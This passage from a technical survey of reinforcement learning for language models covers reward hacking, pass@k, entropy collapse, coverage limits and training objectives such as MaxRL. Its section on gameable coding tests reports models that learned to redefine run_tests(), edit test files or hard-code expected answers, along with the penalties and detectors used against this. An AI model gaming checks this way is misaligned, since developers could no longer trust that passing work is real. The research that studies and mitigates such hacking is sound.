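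The bounds are too loose for choosing α in practice. Suppose the reference policy produces a truly best output and a top-scoring output each 1% of the time. A largest error of only 0.05 then puts the bound for best-of-n above the entire range of rewards. The bound also doesn't get worse as n rises, so the evidence that quality declines at large n comes from experiments. Aminian and colleagues sampled from a one-billion-parameter model and selected outputs with a strong or a weak reward model. With the weak one, quality fell at large n, but it fell less with soft selection. A model judge measured quality, so the "true" reward in this test was also a proxy.

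### Models trained on gameable coding tests

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately created such a flaw and measured real success separately.

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, but a solution that defined its own run_tests() replaced the real one. The prompt named the function without mentioning the flaw. Before training, the model tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of outputs. It learned to exploit it within about 100 updates, and by the end it hacked 79% of test problems, compared with roughly none for a model trained without the flaw. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

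When the real tests were used to identify every hack, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each one kept the hacking rate at about zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Dropping the hacks from the update instead left a hacking rate of 0.9%. But a developer who can identify every hack could fix the reward, so the results with imperfect detectors matter more. With a detector that was wrong 10% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one of three runs with the penalty. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the same researchers used ten seeds and found that penalties based on learned detectors gave limited protection, while adding easier problems reduced hacking.

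Hacking can also begin before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the Countdown number puzzle as two files, one for the solution and one containing the test, and let them edit both. Two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model. All of these solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. Reinforcement learning then raised one 7-billion-weight Qwen model's hacking rate to 96%, although a Llama model of similar size stayed near zero. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is again vulnerable here, because a filter that uses a gameable test keeps solutions that cheat.

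The behaviour spread to HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Among the Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38%. These figures are approximate because a model judge identified the hacks. The hacks on HumanEval copied expected answers into the code instead of overwriting the test, as the model had done on the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues got the best result by removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning. Hacking then stayed near zero, and the model really solved about 78% of the puzzles. Penalties during reinforcement learning also worked, and the largest penalty reduced the hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Comparing the files before and after was enough to detect these hacks. Telling the model not to modify the tests reduced hacking too, but with the strictest wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

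Evidence is mixed on whether reward hacking spreads beyond the training tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b in hackable coding environments. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a hack could pass, but rose only slightly on two other sets of tasks. Earlier training on principles that included never gaming an evaluation did not prevent the model from learning to hack. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, training on documents that presented hacking as acceptable did not stop hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour.

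Reward hacking can also be reduced without changing the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt tokens, to keep training from changing how the model represents the task. On three tasks, this kept the hacking rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training.

Fixing the environment should still come first. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies a remedy inside the model, acknowledges that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. The search for flaws can begin before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) runs a separate "hack agent" in each environment to look for leaked solutions and other exploits, fixes what the agent finds, and runs it again. The agent found many exploits that had not appeared in training and that the existing clean-up had missed.

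### When failing fast pays

A reward formula can be flawed even when every measurement in it is accurate. In *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) train agents to write machine-learning programs that perform well and run quickly. The reward is the program's performance score minus ρ times its running time, where ρ estimates how much reward the agent's best programs earn per second.

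When the reward includes a penalty for running time, a program that crashes immediately can get a higher reward than one that works. Suppose the penalty ρ is 0.01 per second. A program that scores 0.8 after 100 seconds gets 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while one that crashes after a second and scores zero gets −0.01. To prevent this, Tian and Yang count every failure as taking the full time limit and subtract another 10. With a limit of 600 seconds, a crash gets −6 − 10 = −16. Before training, it is worth calculating by hand the rewards for an empty answer, an immediate crash and a refusal.

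### Choosing which outputs people score

When labels are expensive, it helps to collect them for comparisons on which reward models disagree. An *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from different random weights, can identify these comparisons. Suppose every model in the ensemble gives output A a 50% chance of being preferred to output B. One more label would then change their predictions little. If half of them predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is more likely to be right. The variance of the predictions distinguishes the two cases, since it is zero in the first and 0.16 in the second.

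In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared reward model predicted which response in each pair would be preferred. The program requested a label for the pair whose predictions varied most across the ensemble. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, "positive" and "neutral" made an informative pair, while "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." did not. After every 64 labels, the program updated both the reward model and the policy.

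This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional one that used 200,000. The conventional method collected all its labels on responses from the original model and only then trained the policy, so part of the tenfold reduction comes from updating continuously. A larger reward model trained on human choices simulated the raters, both to provide the labels and to judge the results. Real raters may be less consistent. The abstract also mentions a thousandfold reduction, with one million labels matching a billion, but that figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, and no experiment used that many labels.

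### Checking a claimed improvement

A rising reward shows that optimisation is working, but the outputs may not be better. The most direct test is to check them with a second verifier that was not used in training or selection and that makes different mistakes. If two verifiers each pass 1% of wrong answers independently, both pass only one wrong answer in 10,000. When 1% of all answers are correct, about half of the answers that pass one verifier are wrong, compared with about 1% of those that pass both. Two verifiers built from the same model may share most of their errors, so the second would add little.

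Someone should also read a random sample of the outputs that scored well. If 5% of these outputs are hacks, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Successes on prompts where the starting model failed are the most useful to read, because newly learned hacks will be most common there. Low-scoring outputs are also worth reading, since the checker may be rejecting correct answers because of their format.

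The test prompts must not have influenced the training, the choice of checkpoint or the wording of the judge's instructions. For code, the tests run on each program should also be new, because a program can pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

Training with several seeds is essential when reward hacking is possible. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, most runs either showed no hacking or reached hacking rates of 40 to 60%, so an average over a few runs can be misleading. If a remedy fails in a third of runs, the chance of seeing no failures is 67% with one run, 30% with three, and less than 2% with ten.

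The trained model should beat best-of-n from the starting model at equal compute, and a pass@k comparison can test whether it solves problems the starting model doesn't. The second verifier must score both sides of the best-of-n comparison, because if the checker that selects the outputs also grades them, every false pass it selects counts as a success for best-of-n.

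## How far training goes beyond the starting model

Comparing pass@k before and after training helps to distinguish *sharpening*, which makes the starting model's occasional successes more frequent, from new ability. Strictly speaking, all improvement is sharpening, because the softmax function gives every token, and therefore every possible text, a probability above zero. In practice, a solution is new if the starting model wouldn't find it in any feasible number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this criterion, counting the boundary of what a model can solve as moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of samples.

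### When the starting model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with pass/fail rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

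A GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems with a 7-billion-weight model shows how the gap develops:

| Updates | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The early losses are small. Yue and colleagues also trained the same model with five other algorithms, and pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the starting model. Pass@256 declined clearly only with longer training, when pass@1 on new problems was hardly improving.

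Lucky guesses are a serious problem when k is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On AIME, the starting model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had at least one for four of six. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

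The trained models solved few problems that the starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The crossover can occur when success rates differ across problems. Suppose the starting model solves half of the problems 30% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. The trained model can still solve the harder half, but it needs about 1,000 attempts per problem instead of 50. A crossover therefore shows that training made rare solutions less likely. It doesn't show that the trained model can no longer produce them, or that no other training could have added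 new ones.

The results also depend on the sampling settings. At every step, the program sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability, so it could never produce a solution that needed a less likely token. The largest models tested had 32 billion weights, and the results may not hold for much larger models. They also may not hold for much longer training.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its starting model at every k. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included solutions that the smaller model would rarely or never have written itself.

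### A few different choices

Training with rewards favours correct outputs, whether or not they were likely under the starting model. The word "sharpening" can suggest that training only exaggerates the model's existing preferences. In the toy case, exaggerating them by raising the four probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling gives the wrong answer A 88% of the time and reduces the success rate from 20% to 0.7%.

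In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of improving a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems. Training with GRPO nearly doubled the success rate, while sampling after raising the starting model's probabilities to the fourth power brought no consistent gain. They then had the starting model write the text but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens, which was at about 4% of positions.

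| Source of the text | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Starting model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Starting model, with the trained model's choices at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The starting model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else made a few of its decisions. Those decisions had large effects, since the mixed texts were almost twice as long as the starting model's own. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so most of the accuracy gain is possible without the full loss of variety. But the mixture must run both models at every step, so it is useful for analysis but poorly suited to serving users.

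Problems that a model starts to solve after training may be ones it could already solve some of the time. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model got wrong before training and solved after it, choosing the most likely token at every step. When they sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem, it solved every problem at least once. The test was mild because a single sample already succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. With only 29 problems, it's also possible that up to a tenth of such problems are beyond the starting model and none were included.

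In a separate experiment with a general 1.5-billion-weight model, Du and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from formatting. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker. The starting model answered 30.0% of questions correctly, but put the correct answer inside the marker on only 5.0%. After training was extended by 2,000 updates, both figures were 40.8%. The reward rose by 36 percentage points, of which about 11 came from better answers. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, on which 11 points is slightly less than two standard errors, so the evidence for better reasoning is suggestive.

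Worked examples in the prompt can produce part of the same improvement without training. In one comparison, they raised a starting model's score on grade-school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On harder competition problems, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, far below the trained model's 61.4%. Comparing the models on one sampled answer per problem (k = 1), without examples in the prompt, can therefore make training seem to have taught much more than it did, especially on easy problems.

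### From no successes to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for the opposing view, that training can go beyond the starting model. The researchers adapted a puzzle game in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for the solutions. In one family of problems, the model must write a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 other problems from the same family, it solved all 100.

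Ordinary training with a pass/fail reward made no progress, because every output failed and every advantage was zero. The successful training had two stages:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
2. The reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 updates, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

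The first stage made complete successes frequent enough to appear in samples. Each update used 768 outputs, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a success about every 13 updates, or roughly 35 in 450 updates. In a GRPO group of 16 with one success, that success has an advantage of 3.9, so even rare successes have a strong effect. The second stage was necessary because partial credit also rewards programs that don't lead to a complete solution. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes all the tests in which accepting is correct.

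The starting model's chance of success may not have been zero, since no successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average rate of up to about 0.02%. But training with a pass/fail reward alone didn't find any successes, and 128 attempts per problem is more than most users would pay for, so for practical purposes the model gained an ability.

Easier problems of the right kind could replace the first stage. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target family. The intermediate family about matching patterns led to near-complete success. The other, which treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers, left the model stuck at low success rates. With partial credit on a harder family, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and no program passed them all.

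The new skills transferred unevenly. In a separate experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls from problems that each involved one complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. After training, it solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined certain pairs of complications, up from almost none. It solved fewer than 10% of the hardest versions of the trained problems, and almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

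### Why outputs become less varied

The fall in pass@256 usually comes with a fall in entropy. For one choice among several actions, the entropy is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero when one action is certain. Suppose a small update adds η · A(a) to the logit of every action, where A(a) is its advantage and η is the step size. The softmax function then changes each probability by about η · π(a) · A(a), since the average advantage is zero. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

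change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

The covariance is positive when likely actions tend to have above-average rewards. Updates then make those actions even more likely and entropy falls. When good actions are unlikely, entropy rises at first. Both happen in the toy case. The table compares the starting policy with a later one that usually gives the correct answer C:

| | A | B | C | D | Covariance | Change in entropy |
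|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | |
| Advantages | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 | +0.80 | −0.21 | +0.21η |
| Later probabilities | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.12 | | |
| Advantages | −0.92 | −0.92 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.20 | −0.20η |

A pretrained model is similar to the trained policy at most tokens, because its most likely token is usually reasonable. *Entropy collapse* is the point in training at which the policy puts so much probability on a few outputs that its samples are nearly identical and sampling stops producing alternatives.

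Some loss of entropy is unavoidable. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the maximum possible entropy falls as the success rate rises, once the success rate exceeds that of choosing among all outputs at random. With K correct outputs, M wrong ones and a success rate p, the maximum is

H(p) + p log K + (1 − p) log M,

where H(p) is the entropy of the pass/fail outcome. For ten correct outputs and ten million wrong ones, the maximum falls from 13.9 nats at a success rate of 20% to 4.0 at 90%. Most of this decline is the removal of wrong answers, which nobody will miss. The harmful part is the loss of variety among the correct ones. A toy model that gives C and D equally often has a success rate of 100% and an entropy of 0.69, while one that always gives C has the same success rate and no entropy. Entropy alone is therefore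 a poor measure of quality, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that its correlation with performance depends heavily on the task.

The same paper traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and controls it by changing those tokens' weight in the loss. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead puts the largest KL penalty on tokens where the model is already confident and the covariance is high. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping at PPO's lower limit raises entropy and clipping at its upper limit reduces it, and that adjusting the two limits can prevent collapse and improve pass@k.

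Sampling with more randomness is less effective. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't stop it. Yue and colleagues also raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's, so the two distributions differed in more than their overall randomness. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Evolution strategies, which did better than GRPO at pass@32 in the earlier comparison, don't use this update rule.

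### Coverage: when good outputs are too rare

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on what any algorithm can do when the starting model almost never produces a good output. They measure rarity with the coverage coefficient,

C_cov = the largest value of π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and outputs,

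where π_β is the best policy under a KL penalty. In the toy case with β = 0.5, it is 3.2. If the best policy gives an output half the time and the starting model gives it once in a million tries, it is at least 500,000. Roughly speaking, this is how many samples it takes to find a good output by chance.

In their framework, an algorithm can see outputs only by sampling them, either from the starting model or from reweighted versions of it,

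π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the output, θ is a list of d weights that the algorithm chooses, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of their products. For rewards with a range of 1, the theorem covers any algorithm that has to work whenever C_cov is at most C. In the worst case, such an algorithm must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth of all possible outputs, which is hopeless for text, or draw at least a constant times

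min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

samples. The proof hides one good output that the starting model rarely produces. The algorithm can sample from the starting model until the output turns up, which takes about C draws. Or it can guess weights θ that make the output common, but only a tiny fraction of the possible directions work, and the number of guesses grows exponentially with d. The middle term appears because the KL penalty limits how much the best policy can favour a rare output.

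With β = 0.07, 3,000 dimensions and C = 500,000, the middle term is the smallest, at about 1,300, so the guaranteed minimum is far below the half million draws that plain sampling would need. This minimum applies only to the number of samples, not the number of rewards. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many samples but requests rewards only for informative outputs, so the number of rewards doesn't depend on coverage. This is useful when the rewards come from people or slow experiments.

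Real systems can escape several of the theorem's assumptions:

- Outputs can come from elsewhere. A person, a stronger model or a search program can supply a solution that the starting model would never sample.
- The hidden output is a worst case. Many real tasks give partial credit that leads towards a solution, as the robot puzzles did.
- The proof uses a single prompt. In practice, training on easier prompts can raise the success rate on harder ones.
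- The description φ is fixed, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Ordinary training changes the other layers too.

An algorithm can also explore one token at a time, restarting from partial outputs. In the earlier example, where the better policy doubles the probability of each of 100 token choices, the ratio is 2^100 for the whole output but only 2 for each token. Foster and colleagues prove that another of their algorithms needs a number of samples that depends on the ratio for each token rather than for the whole output. The result requires the best policy to have a simple form at every token, which isn't true in general, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

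### How much a pass or fail can teach

Information theory gives another reason why rare successes are hard to learn from. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. By contrast, showing the model a correct answer to which it had given probability p carries −log₂ p bits:

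| Success rate | Bits in a pass/fail reward | Bits in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

The last column assumes only one correct answer. Rewards are least informative when the model has the most to learn. If every tenfold increase in the success rate takes a similar amount of training, most of the training needed to go from 0.001% to 50% happens while rewards provide almost no information. This also explains why researchers so often find that training makes existing successes more common, because without any successes to begin with, training would have almost no information to use.

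Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning compares even less well with pretraining when outputs are long. During most of pretraining, when a model learns to predict existing text, each token provides perhaps three bits of information. A reasoning problem that takes more than 10,000 tokens to answer provides at most one bit in total, and an agent's run may take a million tokens. Reinforcement learning on such tasks therefore provides between a thousand and a million times less information per token than pretraining. For this reason, Ord suspects that it will deepen skills in the areas developers choose to train but not bring the broad, unplanned improvements that pretraining did.

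He also cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either source. He adds that graded rewards can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are far more useful than others. For example, the exact wording of a hasty website comment is of little use.

The main reply to the argument is that a pass/fail reward is entirely about the task, whereas most of the information in ordinary text concerns other things. A good pretrained model may also need very little information to improve. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, making "Alright" the first word recovered 35% of the improvement, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes at most about 17 bits. A run of 400 updates with 1,024 outputs each can supply up to 51 kilobytes, enough for thousands of such choices but far too little to learn a language.

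Fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs provides a training target at every token but doesn't avoid the limit. The model wrote those tokens, so the only outside information is that the text passed. Text from a stronger model adds outside information at every token. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can raise pass@k where training on rewards didn't.

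The information argument and the coverage theorem imply that the same tasks are hard. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one half takes about 19 bits of information. At the start, each reward carries about 0.00002 bits, so collecting 19 bits at that rate takes almost 900,000 attempts, about as many as it takes to find the output once by chance. If the starting success rate on a prompt is 20%, two attempts carry more than enough information to double it.

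### Signs that a task is out of reach

A team can estimate before training whether a run will contain enough successes. If n samples all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, so 3,000 failures suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000. A run with 400 updates and 1,024 outputs per update would contain about 400 successes at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 40 at 1 in 10,000, and most likely none at 1 in a million. The robot puzzles suggest that a few dozen can be enough.

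Zero successes can also have a trivial cause. The model may know the answer but leave out the required marker, as the small model in Du and colleagues' experiment usually did, or run out of tokens before finishing. Scoring the same outputs with a more lenient checker and adding worked examples to the prompt is an easy way to reveal these cases. Lucky guesses can make the model seem more capable than it is, so the few outputs that pass are worth reading.

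If the failures are real and a program can measure progress, for example by counting the tests passed, partial rewards are a natural first remedy. They give more information than pass-or-fail rewards, but they can be easier to exploit. The partial score should rise, and complete successes should appear soon after it levels off. If none appear by then, as on the harder robot puzzles, continuing with the same reward is unlikely to help.

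The next option is to train on easier problems, which should need the same kind of reasoning as the target, since similar difficulty alone wasn't enough. When a solution is already known, the model can start with most of it and complete the rest, then get less of it in later stages. Demonstrations from people or a stronger model are the most direct remedy when the starting model lacks a necessary idea, because the model doesn't have to find it by chance.

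These aids are needed only until complete successes appear regularly. Training can then switch to the pass/fail reward, with regular tests of pass@k on held-out problems. If pass@1 has stopped rising on those problems and pass@256 is falling, further training is only removing rare solutions, and an earlier checkpoint is the better model for anyone who can sample many attempts per problem.

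## Training objectives for rare successes

Expected reward counts equal gains in success rate equally, so raising one prompt's success rate from 0 to 0.1 counts as much as raising another's from 0.9 to 1. This is the right objective when users take the first answer they get, because either change gives ten more correct answers per 100 requests. But if a verifier checks four samples per request, the first change raises the share of requests with at least one correct answer from 0% to 34%, while the second raises it only from 99.99% to 100%.

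The two gains also differ in difficulty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) points out that a model with a 90% success rate only has to produce its existing solutions more often, while a model that almost always fails may need a new approach. Training on expected reward therefore tends to make the easy gains first, which contributes to sharpening.

### The pass@k gradient

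If the system will get k checked tries, training can maximise pass@k directly. For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chain rule gives

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

The ordinary policy gradient for that prompt is ∇p, so only the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) is new. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 samples all fail, the only case where one more success matters. For k = 4, the weight is 3.9 at a success rate p of 0.01, 2.0 at 0.20 and 0.004 at 0.90.

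The weight that pass@k gives each prompt's gradient is never negative, so on any single prompt a small step that raises pass@k also raises the success rate, pass@1. But training on pass@k can lower average pass@1, because all prompts share the same model parameters. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.06 and lowers it on an easy one from 0.90 to 0.88. Average pass@1 falls by 0.5 percentage points, while average pass@4 rises by 1.7 points.

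In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in five runs that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on pass@8. After 500 updates, pass@8 on held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives pointed in almost unrelated directions at the start and in partly opposite directions by the end. The conflict arises only if improving the hard prompts harms the others, and a larger k makes it worse by giving the hard prompts more weight. They recommend raising k cautiously and checking for such interference before training.

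### Graded rewards: max@k

For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. It favours a mixture of safe and risky outputs. Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.5, and a risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With one try, the safe approach is better. With two independent tries, the best policy chooses the safe approach 60% of the time. Its expected maximum is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for always choosing the safe approach and 0.44 for always choosing the risky one.

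Coordinated tries do better still, with one safe and one risky try giving 0.625. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that letting later tries depend on the results of earlier ones can raise the best achievable max@k by about 24% in some problems with many tries. The policy only has to remember the best earlier score and the reward collected so far in the current try. They also prove that learning the best policy for max@k takes about k times as many samples as learning it for expected reward, because small chances of a high score matter more and are hard to measure.

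*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) starts from PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis, to estimate the max@k gradient from a group of outputs. PKPO's usual signal is the amount by which an output's reward exceeds the best reward among k − 1 others, or zero if it doesn't, averaged over all choices of the others from the group. The gradient is correct on average, but because the signal is never negative, training raises the probability of mediocre outputs too and relies on later samples to cancel the error.

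The remedy of Takashiro and colleagues, MaxPO, centres the signal so that the advantages in each group sum to zero. An output's advantage is the average best reward over all subsets of k outputs that include it, minus the average over all subsets of k that don't. The second average doesn't depend on the output being scored, so the gradient remains unbiased. For a group of four and k = 2:

| Reward | Ordinary leave-one-out advantage | PKPO signal | MaxPO advantage |
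|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.53 | 0.53 | +0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

The outputs that score 0.2 and 0.4 get the same MaxPO advantage, because the second scores higher than only the first, and a pair containing both counts equally for both. The method needs at least k + 1 outputs per prompt.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, centring reduced estimated gradient variance by 77.4% at the end of training. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher than with PKPO on this model, and 5.2% higher on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO remained competitive at very small k. Takashiro and colleagues also show that two other published estimators, once centred, differ from theirs only in scale or in dividing by the group's standard deviation, so centring the advantages matters more than which of the three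 estimators is used.

### Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning

Training on pass@k requires choosing k in advance, and a prompt gets almost no weight once k samples nearly always include a success. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) avoids the choice by maximising the average of log p over prompts, where p is the probability that a single sample succeeds. The gradient for each prompt is ∇p/p, which gives more weight to prompts with low success rates. This is also the standard objective of supervised learning, where p is the probability of the correct label.

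The logarithm turns out to combine pass@k for every k. Multiplying the pass@k weight by 1/k leaves (1 − p)^(k−1), and adding these terms gives

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

The gradient of log p is the sum of all the pass@k gradients, each multiplied by 1/k. The gradient of expected reward is only the first term. Davis and Recht had shown that averaging over a prompt's successes approximately maximises log p. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with N samples this average is an unbiased estimate of the sum of the first N terms, which equals the gradient of p multiplied by (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. Extra samples therefore change the objective, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise in the gradient estimate.

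The algorithm, MaxRL, differs from GRPO in one line:

1. Sample N outputs for a prompt and compute their average reward, r̄.
2. If r̄ is zero, skip the prompt.
3. Otherwise, give each output the advantage (R − r̄)/r̄.

If one of 16 outputs succeeds, it gets an advantage of +15 and each failure gets −1. If 12 succeed, each gets +0.33 and each failure still gets −1. Subtracting r̄ reduces noise, but because the program skips groups without a success, it also removes the last of the N terms. The resulting weights on ∇p are:

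| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@4 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| GRPO, large groups | 10.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 outputs | 14.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| log p | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.1 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also gives more weight to hard prompts, but it gives more weight to very easy ones too. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this extra weight on easy prompts contributes to the loss of variety when the training set contains many of them.

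The first test of MaxRL was image classification, where log p can be computed exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched training on the exact objective, while REINFORCE made little progress from its low starting accuracy. In training on a million mazes, MaxRL with four outputs per maze beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 it beat GRPO with 128. A third experiment trained a 360-million-weight model for up to 50 passes through the GSM8K training set. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-try accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak, and its pass@k fell much less.

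The most relevant test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's, and its pass@k at large k exceeded both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO's results.

MaxRL's advantage in single-try accuracy may not hold generally. In one comparison in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), REINFORCE reached 24.81% on mathematics and MaxRL reached 23.99%, although MaxRL had the higher pass@32. *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but its evidence comes only from early runs that were not a controlled comparison.

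### Tail-likelihood reinforcement learning

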